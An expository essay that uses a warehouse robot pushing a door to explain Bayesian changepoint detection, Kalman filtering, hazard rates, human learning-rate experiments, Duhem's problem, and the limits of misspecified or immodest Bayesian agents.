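The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their combined probability falls below a limit such as one in 10,000. They tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while a well was drilled, where the average reading jumps from one layer of rock to the next. The estimated run length dropped to near zero at the jumps, and the predicted range of readings widened just after each jump, as it should when only a few observations still apply.

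Their derivation assumes that successive runs are unrelated, so after a reset the new run starts from the same general prior even if the world has returned to an earlier condition. The agent that Alegre and colleagues built keeps its old models for this case. The two methods could be combined by treating each stored model as one more candidate for the start of a new run.

### The Kalman gain

A hinge that rusts a little every day has no changepoint to find. For quantities that drift, engineers commonly use the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Suppose the robot tracks the force needed to open the door, measured in newtons. It keeps an estimate of the force and a variance, P, that expresses how far off the estimate may be. The true force drifts between pushes by a random amount with variance Q, and each reading contains noise with variance R. At every push, the filter does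 the following:

P⁻ = P + Q

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

estimate ← estimate + K × (reading − estimate)

P ← (1 − K) × P⁻

K is the Kalman gain, the share of each prediction error that the robot adds to its estimate. It sets how much weight a new reading gets relative to the existing estimate. When the estimate is uncertain and the readings are precise, K is near 1 and the reading largely replaces the estimate. When the estimate is good and the readings are noisy, K is near 0.

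If R is 16, Q is 0.8 and P is 3.2, then P⁻ is 4 and the gain K is 4/20, or 0.2. An estimate of 40 newtons and a reading of 50 then give a new estimate of 42. P returns to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the gain stays at 0.2 for every later push. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that the speed of the drift and the noise of the readings together determine this lasting value.

Suppose the designer assumes that the force never drifts and sets Q to zero. Each reading then reduces P, and nothing increases it again. If P starts at 4, the gain is 1/5 at the first reading, 1/6 at the second, and about 1/10,000 after 10,000 readings. If the hinge then seizes and the force jumps by 10 newtons, the next reading moves the estimate by a thousandth of a newton. This filter would need another 10,000 readings to cover half the jump, while the filter with a gain of 0.2 needs about three.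 The robot that gave all its pushes equal weight was slow to change its route for the same reason.

The readings don't appear in the formulas for P and K. If a filter assumes no drift, its estimated uncertainty therefore shrinks at the same rate whether its predictions are right or badly wrong. Even with drift, a reading of 200 newtons gets the same 20% weight as a reading of 41. This is correct if the force drifts in small random steps, because an error of 160 newtons is then almost certainly noise. The rule works poorly when the force jumps suddenly. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates this with a fictional stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. An estimate with a constant learning rate follows the price well before the jump and badly just after it.

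The filter also needs the right values of Q and R, which can't be determined from the size of the errors alone. Suppose the prediction errors in the example double in size, raising their variance from 20 to 80. The best gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1 if the sensor has become noisier, but rises to 0.8 if the force has started to drift faster. The robot can tell these causes apart by the order of the errors. Faster drift produces several errors in the same direction because the estimate keeps lagging behind, while noise produces errors that often change direction. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* argues that an efficient learner has to estimate both quantities together, and criticizes earlier models for estimating one while treating the other as known.

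### Where the hazard rate comes from

Adams and MacKay chose their hazard rates by hand. They expected a change every 250 measurements in the drilling data, every 250 trading days (about a year) in the volatility of American share prices, and every 1,000 weeks in the rate of fatal explosions in coal mines. *BLAST* (2025), which extends their method to images, recommends using knowledge of the system when available and a constant rate otherwise. A constant rate means that a change is equally likely at every step, however long the current run has lasted. This would suit a door that breaks when a forklift hits it. A hinge that wears out needs a hazard rate that increases with the run length, which Adams and MacKay's formulas allow.

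An agent can also learn the hazard rate. If it could see the changepoints, it would only have to count them. Five faults in a year across fifty doors, each pushed a hundred times a day, is one change in 365,000 pushes. Usually the agent can't see the changepoints, so Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, add a level to the model that lets the agent infer the hazard rate from the same data it uses to find the changes. Each estimate improves the other, because an agent that knows how often changes occur is better at recognizing one.

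However, it is hard to learn the rate of rare changes from a single history. A robot that has pushed one door 10,000 times without a fault can be fairly sure that the hazard rate is below three in 10,000, but its record fits a rate of one in 100,000 almost as well as one in a million. Data from other doors would help far more than another few thousand pushes on this one.

An error in the hazard rate often does little harm, because the evidence the robot needs depends on the logarithm of the rate. If the rate is set a hundred times too low, the robot needs another 4.6 units of evidence to reach the same probability. Each push of the faulty door supplies 0.83 units, so the error adds between five and six pushes. The delay is much longer for subtle changes. If the success rate drops only to 90%, each push supplies 0.021 units and the same error adds about 220 pushes. If the hazard rate is set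 to exactly zero, the robot can never conclude that the door has changed since the robot began.

If the robot assumes too high a rate of change, it discards old observations too quickly and suspects changes that haven't happened. With an expected run of 100 pushes, it bases its estimate on roughly the last hundred, and the likely error is about two percentage points instead of a fifth of a point. A sound door fails twice in a row about once in every 420 pushes, so with the 1% prior the robot would reach a 50% probability of a fault every four days. In the extreme case, where the world changes at every step, the last observation doesn't help predict the next one, and the best prediction is the long-run average.

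### How people respond to surprising outcomes

Psychologists have tested whether people adjust to surprises in this way. In many of these experiments, a person's estimate moves by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction, called the learning rate, plays the same role as the Kalman gain.

In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain represents two kinds of uncertainty separately. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a cue or action, such as the door's usual failure rate of one in twenty. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the rules may have changed. In their theory, as the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes it, the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

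Later evidence partly supports this division. *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* reports an experiment on 128 healthy volunteers that used drugs to block the receptors for these chemicals and for dopamine. It linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes, as the theory predicts. Acetylcholine seemed to influence whether people put a surprise down to chance or to a change of context, which is a broader role than signalling known noise. *How uncertain are you?* used pupil size as an indirect sign of noradrenaline activity and found that the two kinds of uncertainty interact, since high noise made real changes harder to detect, as Bayes' rule predicts. If a sound door failed on one push in four, a failure would be only twice as likely with the faulty door, instead of ten times as likely.

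*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world changes more often. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which would pay. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, the likelier colour was correct 80% of the time, but it switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the volunteers did the volatile phase first. Whichever phase came first, the volunteers' learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, and close to those of a Bayesian program that estimated the rate of change from the outcomes.

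The program predicted 87% of the volunteers' choices. A model with one constant learning rate per person predicted 85%, and a model with a separate rate for each phase predicted 86%. The differences are small, but Behrens and colleagues had fitted the other models' learning rates to the volunteers' choices, while the Bayesian program had no learning rate to fit. A version of the program that expected sudden jumps did about as well as the original, which expected gradual drift, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of change the volunteers expected.

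*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports the same pattern in another experiment. The average learning rate rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. A rate of 0.39 is surprisingly high when nothing is changing, since the best rate in a stable world falls towards zero as observations accumulate.

In 2010 Matthew Nassar and colleagues measured how people respond to individual changepoints. Thirty volunteers predicted the next in a series of numbers between 0 and 300. The numbers varied around an average that jumped without warning, about once every 25 trials. After each number, the volunteers moved their prediction part of the way towards it, so the researchers could read off the learning rate for every trial. They compared the results with a simplified version of Adams and MacKay's method that keeps a single expected run length.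 *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the formulas for the same task:

Ω = U × H / (U × H + N × (1 − H))

α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred. U is the probability of seeing the new number if the average has jumped, which is about 1/300 for every number, and N is the probability of seeing it if the average has not. The learning rate, α, combines Ω with τ, the person's remaining uncertainty about the current average, which shrinks as more numbers arrive. If Ω is 0, the learning rate is τ, much like the gain of a Kalman filter. If Ω is 1, the new number replaces the old prediction.

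With a hazard rate of 0.04, a τ of 0.1, and predictions with a standard deviation of 10, a number that misses the prediction by 10 gives an Ω of 0.6% and a learning rate of about 0.1. A miss of 30 gives 24% and a rate of 0.32, and a miss of 40 gives 91% and a rate of 0.92. The weight of an observation rises steeply once the error is too large to be plausible noise, whereas in a Kalman filter the weight doesn't depend on the size of the error.

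The volunteers' learning rates jumped after changepoints and then declined over the following trials, though less sharply than the model's. Each volunteer's average learning rate fell between 0.07 and 0.71, and the hazard rates that best fitted their behaviour were mostly well above the true 0.04. Volunteers with high fitted hazard rates predicted well just after a change but poorly in stable periods, and those with low ones did the reverse.

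*Consistency within change* tested 219 people twice on a version of the task and found the jump in learning rate both times. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people estimated changing quantities in one task and changing probabilities in another. Their estimates correlated with the best possible ones at 0.96 for quantities and 0.80 for probabilities. The gap is understandable, because a single number far from the average can reveal a jump, while a single success or failure reveals little about a probability. The warehouse robot has the harder task of estimating a probability for its door.

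According to *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, people also tend to assume by default that the statistics of their surroundings change abruptly and without warning, even when those statistics are stable. This could explain both the high hazard rates in Nassar's experiment and the learning rate of 0.39 without volatility. The assumption is a mistake in the laboratory but may be a reasonable prior for ordinary life.

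It is less certain whether volatility in general raises learning rates. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the experimental evidence mixed, since some studies have found higher rates in more volatile environments and others the opposite. Differences in what people take to be noise could explain some of the disagreement. In the hinge example, the right gain for the same increase in errors was either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on what caused the increase.

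The choice of models may also hide some of the variety in how people learn. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* argues that Kalman filters, changepoint models and similar models all fix in advance how learning responds to uncertainty or surprise. For example, learning in a Kalman filter always slows as confidence grows, and learning in a changepoint model speeds up only when the evidence for a change is strong. A researcher who fits one of these models to a person's data gets an estimate of the hazard rate or the drift even if that person learns in some other way.

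## Telling a changed world from a faulty sensor or bad luck

So far the robot has attributed every reported failure to the door, but it sees the door only through its camera. When it predicts that a push will open the door, it assumes that the door works as before, the camera reads the door correctly, the motors carry out the push, and nobody is leaning on the other side. If the camera then shows a closed door, either at least one of these assumptions is false or the push failed by chance, as some do even when the door works as before. The robot can't tell which from this observation alone.

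### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty for physics in the early twentieth century. Scientists derive a prediction from a theory and auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction refutes only the combination of theory and assumptions. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) discusses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's answer, in which scientists protect the core of the theory and blame a suitable auxiliary assumption. Lakatos conceded that they could defend any theory this way. Many Bayesians think they have a better answer, which Mayo, a critic of their approach, traces to a calculation that the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979.

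Dorling's example is the moon's slow acceleration, which astronomers had measured. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for it, and scientists counted this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the measurements. Scientists lost little confidence in Newton's theory. They gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. If the earth turns more slowly, the days get longer and the moon appears to speed up.

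Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, simplifies the calculation to two formulas. T is the theory, H is the auxiliary assumption, and r is the share of the rival theories' combined probability that belongs to rivals able to explain the result without giving up H:

odds of T after = odds of T before / (1 + r × odds of H before)

odds of H after = r × P(T is false) × odds of H before

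The formulas assume that T and H were independent beforehand, that together they rule out the result, and that without H the theory explains the result as well as its rivals do. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 90% and the auxiliary assumption 60%. He put r at 2%, because nearly all serious rivals to Newton had the same trouble with the moon. The odds of the theory then fall only from 9 to 8.7, while those of the auxiliary assumption fall from 1.5 to 0.003. The first row of the table gives the same result in probabilities:

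| Theory before | Assumption before | Rivals that explain the result | Theory after | Assumption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% | 56% | 7% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% | 8% | 91% |

In the second and third rows, the auxiliary assumption starts out more probable than the theory, but the result still lowers the assumption's probability more. The last row applies the formulas to a case where every rival predicts the result, and there the theory's probability falls sharply. Dorling concludes that the initial probabilities matter less than how well the alternatives explain what happened.

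The same reasoning applies in the warehouse. Suppose the door and the camera are equally likely to break, and 49 out of 50 door faults jam the door shut, while the other leaves it opening half the time. The camera then sometimes reports the door open and sometimes closed. A jam can't explain the open reports, so if a broken camera would produce such a mixture, the robot should put the odds at about fifty to one that the camera is at fault.

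A failed prediction can support the theory behind it. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong evidence for the currents, because without them there was almost no reason to expect an effect of that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy. Similarly, if a robot arm always moves in the predicted direction but exactly half as far, the agent's model of the arm is mostly right, with one wrong number.

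Close agreement can also be a sign of trouble. Dorling imagines a test of extrasensory perception in which the subject guesses a thousand cards without a mistake, and argues that this should make people suspect cheating. Force readings at the hinge normally scatter by about 4 newtons, so if the gauge returns exactly 40.0 five times in a row, it has probably frozen, even though every reading agrees with the model.

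Dorling's approach has a weakness in that it relies on his own estimates of how scientists of the time would have bet. He checked that his conclusion holds for priors for H from just under 50% to 99%, but a scientist who knew of better rivals to Newton's theory should have reached a different conclusion. The formulas only show what to conclude from given beliefs, so astronomers needed separate evidence about the earth to find out whether its rotation was slowing.

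### A broken door or a broken camera

Suppose the camera can develop a fault that makes it report a closed door after half of all pushes, whatever the door did. The robot gives this fault a prior of 1%, the same as for the faulty door, and ignores the small chance of both at once. The camera then reports three failures in a row. If the door and camera both work, three pushes would produce that result once in 8,000 times, but with either fault they would produce it once in eight. By Bayes' rule, the faulty door and the faulty camera each have a probability of about 48%, and bad luck has about 5%.

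The robot is now 95% sure that something is wrong but can't tell which of the two faults it is. More pushes on the same door won't help, because both faults would produce failure reports at the same rate. After another hundred pushes with about fifty reported failures, bad luck would be practically ruled out and each fault would have a 50% probability. If a broken camera instead reported failure after 60% of pushes, the counts would eventually show which fault it was. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 230 pushes, and the robot would have to know in advance how a broken camera behaves.

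A second instrument settles the matter much faster. Say the robot has a pressure sensor in its bumper that detects whether the door gave way. It is right 95% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the camera's. On the fourth push, the camera reports failure again:

- If the bumper reports that the door opened, the probability of a broken camera rises to 95%.
- If the bumper also reports failure, the probability of a broken door rises to 90%.

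This works only if the two instruments don't fail for the same reason. If one loose power cable feeds both, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Trying a different door would also help, because a fault in the robot's camera would still show up there, but a fault in the first door wouldn't.

The diagnosis doesn't affect which route the robot should take next, as long as it keeps pushing until the camera reports an open door. The short route then averages 50 seconds with either fault, so the long route is better. But the diagnosis does affect what the robot should correct and which sensor it should trust. If the door is broken, the robot should correct one number in its model and keep trusting its camera. If the camera is broken, it should leave the model alone, rely on the bumper, and doubt what the camera has recently reported about every other door.

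### An outlier or a lasting change

Bad luck usually appears in measurements as an outlier, a single extreme reading that has no bearing on the next one. Suppose the robot expects a force of 40 newtons at the hinge and reads 200. If the hinge has seized, the new estimate should be close to 200. If somebody was leaning on the door, the estimate should stay at 40. If the gauge is broken, the estimate should also stay at 40, and the robot should stop relying on the gauge. The Kalman filter with a gain of 0.2 would move the estimate to 72, which is wrong in all three cases.

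One more reading is usually enough to tell an outlier from a lasting change. Suppose the hinge seizes once in 1,000 pushes, somebody leans on the door once in 50, and either could produce a reading of 200. After the first such reading, the odds are 20 to 1 that somebody was leaning. If the next reading is back near 40, the robot was right to wait. If it is near 200 again, leaning explains both readings only if two different people leaned equally hard. If one person in ten would match the first reading, the odds become about 25 to 1 for a seized hinge. Waiting doesn't rule out a broken gauge, which may also keep reading 200.

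### How people treat outliers

*Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response* (d'Acremont and Bossaerts, 2016) tested whether people make this distinction. In the experiment, 31 people steered a simulated robot after a target that moved around a circle. After each move, they chose what fraction of the gap the robot should close, and this fraction was their learning rate for that trial. The target sometimes made a very large jump. In one condition the jumps lasted, and in the other the target went back on the next trial. The unexpected jumps were equally large and equally frequent in both conditions, and participants had to work out for themselves whether the jumps would last.

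When jumps last, the best strategy is to follow large moves closely and small ones less. When jumps reverse, the opposite is best, because a small move is probably real and a large one is probably noise. The participants adjusted in the right direction in both conditions but not far enough, following temporary jumps too much and lasting ones too little. Their excess error, measured against the best possible predictions, was 67% larger when jumps reversed. Practice reduced their total error by 27% when jumps reversed and by 15% when they lasted. Their decisions became quicker with practice only when jumps lasted.

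A simple learning rule fitted the participants' choices better than the Bayesian ideal did. It raises the learning rate when successive errors point the same way and lowers it when they alternate, so it can adapt without information about which condition applies. The direction of successive errors also distinguishes drift from noise in the hinge example.

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), 39 participants placed a shield to block shots from a hidden cannon. In the changepoint condition, the cannon kept its aim for a while and then swung to a random new direction. In the oddball condition, its aim drifted slowly and an occasional shot landed anywhere on the circle. These surprises occurred on about one trial in seven in each condition. The researchers explained each condition beforehand and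 let participants practise with the cannon visible, so they didn't have to work out the rule themselves. Surprising shots made people learn more in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition.

The researchers also recorded the P300, a brain wave that appears about a third of a second after a surprising event. It was larger after both kinds of surprise. A larger P300 predicted more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition, and they found no signal that tracked the amount of learning in both. This fits the idea that the brain registers a surprise first and then interprets it using what it knows about the situation. In the study by d'Acremont and Bossaerts, a wide network of brain areas also responded to both kinds of jump, but only the anterior insula distinguished between them.

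A later study with the same two conditions, *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, again found that people updated more after extreme errors in the changepoint condition than in the other. The difference was largest among those who predicted best. People also seem to give less weight to outcomes that could be ordinary luck. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, when outcomes were noisier, participants were less inclined to repeat a choice that had just turned out well.

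None of these experiments included a faulty sensor, so the participants could take every position on the screen as accurate and only had to decide whether it would last.

### Causes of a prediction error in a machine

Machines have more ways to go wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of work available through September 2026, list four possible causes of a gap between what a world model predicted and what the system observed. For the warehouse robot, they would look like this:

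- The dynamics changed, for example because the hinge broke.
- The observation was out of date, for example because the camera image dated from before the push.
- Something outside the model disturbed the outcome, such as a person leaning on the door.
- The robot never carried out the proposed action, for example because a safety system cut the motors.

The last cause is easy to miss because the robot's records may show a push that never happened. If a safety system cancels one push in ten and the log counts each cancelled push as a failure, a sound door appears to open only 85.5% of the time. A robot that retrains on this log will underestimate how often the door opens. Wang and colleagues allow a model to predict what follows a proposed action only if the model is meant to describe the robot and its safety system together and includes the rule by which the safety system intervenes.

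Wang and colleagues recommend tracing a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the camera image was already old when it arrived, the fault lies in the observations. If the image was current but the robot relied on an older memory of the door, the fault lies in its memory. If the motors didn't do what the plan called for, the fault lies in the execution. If the robot executed the same push as before but it had a different effect, the dynamics model is wrong. Engineers can only apply this rule if they have a record of what the robot actually did and when it made each observation. Experiments on real systems often lack such records, and Wang and colleagues advise leaving the cause open in those cases.

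### Separating causes on a real crane

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that separates some of these causes. It watches a robotic crane only through external cameras, because old machinery often lacks suitable sensors and security rules may forbid connecting to the ones it has. One part of the system estimates the crane's physical properties, such as the strength of each motor, from its recent movements and the operator's commands. A world model uses an estimate of these properties to predict the crane's next state. The researchers trained both parts in simulation, varying motor strength between 50% and 150% of normal.

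AWARE raises an alarm if either of two measures moves too far from its range in normal operation. One is the estimate of the crane's properties, which should shift when a motor weakens. The other is the prediction error, which should rise when something happens that the estimated properties can't represent, such as a collision. To calculate this error, the world model keeps using the estimate from normal operation. If it used the latest estimate, it could adapt to a weak motor and predict the slower movement with little error.

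Five people operated the crane for 240 runs. Nothing went wrong in 80 of them, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and in the other 120 the researchers slowed one of the three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. They scored each detector by average precision, which summarizes performance over all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random alarms scored 0.17. With precise motion tracking, AWARE scored 0.93 and the best alternative 0.90. With cameras alone, the scores were 0.77 and 0.61.

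The advantage with cameras came largely from the estimate of the crane's properties. Detectors that used only prediction error lost an average of 44% of their score when the readings became noisy. Noise affects the estimate less, according to Beddow and colleagues, because AWARE compares it with an estimate from normal operation that is already largely free of noise. The estimate was best at detecting milder motor faults, which fell within the range it had trained on. Prediction error was better at detecting collisions, and it caught more of the motor faults as they became more severe. AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases with cameras and 93% with motion tracking. The estimate took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault began.

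The experiment did not test whether AWARE can tell a faulty crane from a faulty camera. Beddow and colleagues excluded runs in which a camera was blocked or the load left its view, so the camera data were noisy but never broken. A camera fault that made every turn of the crane look half as wide would probably look like a motor running at half strength, for the same reason that the warehouse robot couldn't tell whether its door or its camera was responsible. The monitor may also raise false alarms after harmless changes, such as a mobile robot moving onto different ground, because it compares new data with one fixed record of normal operation.

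## When the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses

The warehouse robot could weigh a broken door against a broken camera because its designer had listed both. Bayes' rule only moves belief among the hypotheses an agent already has. If the true explanation is missing, which statisticians call misspecification, more evidence can make the robot increasingly confident in a false one.

### The nearest wrong answer

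Suppose the door now opens on 80% of pushes, but the robot considers only two success rates, 95% and 50%. A typical run of 100 pushes contains 20 failures. Each success favours 95% by a factor of 1.9 and each failure favours 50% by a factor of 10, so the whole run favours 95% by about 200 to 1. If the robot started with even odds, it is now 99.5% sure that the door still opens on 95% of pushes.

A door that opened 95% of the time would fail 20 or more times in 100 pushes only about once in ten million runs. One that opened half the time would fail 20 or fewer times only about once in two billion runs. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so the evidence favors 95% even though 95% fits it badly.

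Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where belief goes in such cases as the evidence accumulates. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true behaviour of the world. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer families of hypotheses. Belief gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the same measure that set the detection delay in Lorden's formula. For a door that opens 80% of the time and a hypothesis that it opens with probability q, the divergence is

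D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / q) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / (1 − q))

This gives 0.140 for 95% and 0.193 for 50%. The difference, 0.053, is the average evidence per push in favour of 95%. Over 100 pushes it adds up to 5.3, which corresponds to odds of 200 to 1.

Closeness in this sense differs from closeness in percentage points. If the door opened on 77% of pushes, 95% would be the nearer number, but the agent would still come to believe 50%. Failures should be rare if the 95% hypothesis is true, so each one is strong evidence against it. When the true success rate is below 78.2%, the evidence favors 50% on average. At exactly 78.2%, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the odds drift up and down without settling. Berk had already shown by example that belief need not converge.

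Short runs are erratic even when the long-run result is clear. All the counts in this table are ordinary for a door that opens 80% of the time:

| Failures in 100 pushes | What the robot concludes from even odds |
|---|---|
| 16 | 95%, by 26 million to 1 |
| 18 | 95%, by 72,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 95%, by 200 to 1 |
| 22 | 50%, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 24 | 50%, by 650 to 1 |

About a third of such runs favour 50%, so the robot can be nearly certain of one false hypothesis this week and the other next week.

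A robot that acts on its beliefs may stop collecting evidence before it reaches the long run. At 80%, the short route takes 35 seconds on average and is still the better choice, so a false belief in 95% does no harm. But if the robot starts with a 1% suspicion of the 50% fault, a cluster of failures has roughly a 60% chance of pushing that suspicion past 74% at some point, where the long route looks better. The robot then stops pushing the door, so it collects no more evidence and loses ten seconds on every trip. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study agents whose actions affect what they observe, and point out that much of the earlier theory assumed the agent's actions would settle down, which doesn't always happen.

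### Why some hypotheses are always missing

The robot could consider every success rate from 0% to 100%, as Adams and MacKay's run-length method did, and it would soon arrive at about 80%. But if a worn gear made the door fail on every fifth push, the robot would still settle on 80%, the nearest constant rate, and never learn that the failures are predictable. It could add repeating patterns to its hypotheses, then patterns that depend on the weather, and so on.

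De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, notes that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain a further obstacle in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A real agent is part of the world it models and much smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete description of it. The description would also have to include the agent and the description in the agent's memory. Theorists often picture instead an agent that is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and large enough to consider every way the environment might work.

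The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has some prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent embedded in its world can't generally count on this. It may still predict parts of the world very well. The robot can estimate one door's success rate without a theory of the whole warehouse, but it has to expect that its hypotheses leave out some influence on the door.

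### Belot's charge of immodesty

The two-hypothesis robot assigns zero probability to both of its rates being wrong, so it is certain that it will eventually find the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that even Bayesians who leave no possibility off their list are similarly overconfident. He considers an agent that sees an endless sequence of ones and zeros, one at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has a certain property.

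The door's record can serve as the sequence, with 1 for a push that opens it and 0 for a failure. Suppose the question is whether the door will ever settle, so that from some push onwards it always opens or always fails. No finite record decides this, because any record could continue either way. Belot's argument then has four premises:

1. Bayesianism requires a rational agent to assign probabilities to the possible sequences and to update them by Bayes' rule.
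2. Such an agent must give probability 1 to its opinion converging to the truth.
3. On some questions, an agent that keeps an open mind will fail to converge for typical sequences.
4. It is reasonable for an agent that knows this to admit some chance of failure.

He concludes that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty.

The second premise is a theorem. The argument for the third uses an open-minded agent, meaning one whose opinion no finite record can fix for good. We can show this agent only successes until it considers it more likely than not that the door has settled, then mix in failures until it changes its mind, and repeat this forever. The agent never reaches a stable answer, although the correct answer is that the door never settles.

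Belot calls such sequences typical in a topological sense, which he illustrates with a game. Two players take turns adding as many outcomes as they like to the record. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the agent change its mind on every turn. Mathematicians regard a set of sequences as large, or typical, when the second player can always force the sequence into it.

A topologically typical set can nevertheless have probability zero. If a coin is fair, the sequences in which the proportion of heads does not tend to one half are typical, but their total probability is zero. Some critics took Belot to require that agents give typical sets positive probability, which would mean that nobody could rationally be certain that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that the argument needs only the weaker fourth premise, that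 modesty is sometimes permissible.

In his 2016 reply, Adam Elga accepts that modesty is permissible and drops an assumption behind the second premise. Standard probability theory requires countable additivity, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had questioned this rule with the example of a fair lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery because the tickets' equal probabilities would have to sum to 1, but they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. Elga showed that an agent who requires additivity only for finite lists can give positive probability to failing on one of Belot's questions.

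Nielsen and Stewart strengthened this result. For any standard prior, they construct a modest one that gives every finite record the same probability as the original did, but also gives positive probability to failure wherever failure is typical. This answers the philosophical objection with almost no effect on prediction. It doesn't help the robot, however, because its forecasts for the next hundred pushes would be exactly the same as before.

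Brian Weatherson, in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with a single prior but argues that it does not neatly extend to agents with a set of priors. Each prior in the set gives probability 1 to its own success but need not do so for the others. According to Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, Simon Huttegger proposed leaving out distinctions that only infinitely many observations could settle. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks how far the problem extends. For several classes of questions whose answers depend almost continuously on the data, success is typical as well as certain from the agent's point of view. An easy case is whether the door will open on at least 900 of its next 1,000 pushes, since a finite record settles it. Every sufficiently complex class, however, includes some questions for which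 failure is typical.

In *Edenic Orgulity*, Belot (2023) turned the objection into two bets that a player can accept or refuse. A gardener flips a fair coin to choose between a coin whose bias is a rational number and one whose bias is irrational, then tosses the chosen coin forever. To win the first game, the player's guesses must converge on the long-run frequency of heads. To win the second, they must converge on whether that frequency is rational. Winning earns a piece of fruit, and losing brings something very unpleasant. Always guessing the frequency seen so far wins the first game with probability 1 whatever the bias, but no strategy wins the second with probability 1 for every bias. Belot thinks a cautious person may play the first game and refuse the second. A standard Bayesian who prefers winning to not playing will accept both, because Bayesians are certain they will succeed at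 both, whatever their prior.

He also doubts that dropping countable additivity is a satisfactory solution, because he thinks at least some rational priors should be computable and sees obstacles to computing the kind Elga needs. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes extreme cases, not covered by the usual convergence results, in which an agent's probabilities approach certainty in a false hypothesis and the agent cannot tell this from becoming certain of a truth.

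Belot's examples concern completed infinite sequences, which no robot will ever observe, but his point about action applies more directly to real agents. An agent's confidence that it will learn the truth is only as good as its prior, and is therefore a poor guide to which problems it can safely take on. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways for an agent with a finite list of hypotheses to allow for the ones it lacks.

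### Probability for "none of these"

An agent can allow for missing hypotheses by reserving some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under every hypothesis, and the catch-all is too vague to supply one. The statistician George Barnard raised this objection in a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Dennis Lindley answered that posterior probabilities hold only among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that this would be inconsistent.

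Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give rules for adding a hypothesis that the agent had left out. In their example, a food inspector testing dishes for salmonella assumes that 1% are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she first thought the kitchen equally likely to be careful or careless, it is now more than three million times as likely to be careless. But even a careless kitchen had only about one chance in 3,000 of producing five positives, so she wonders whether the test strips are contaminated.

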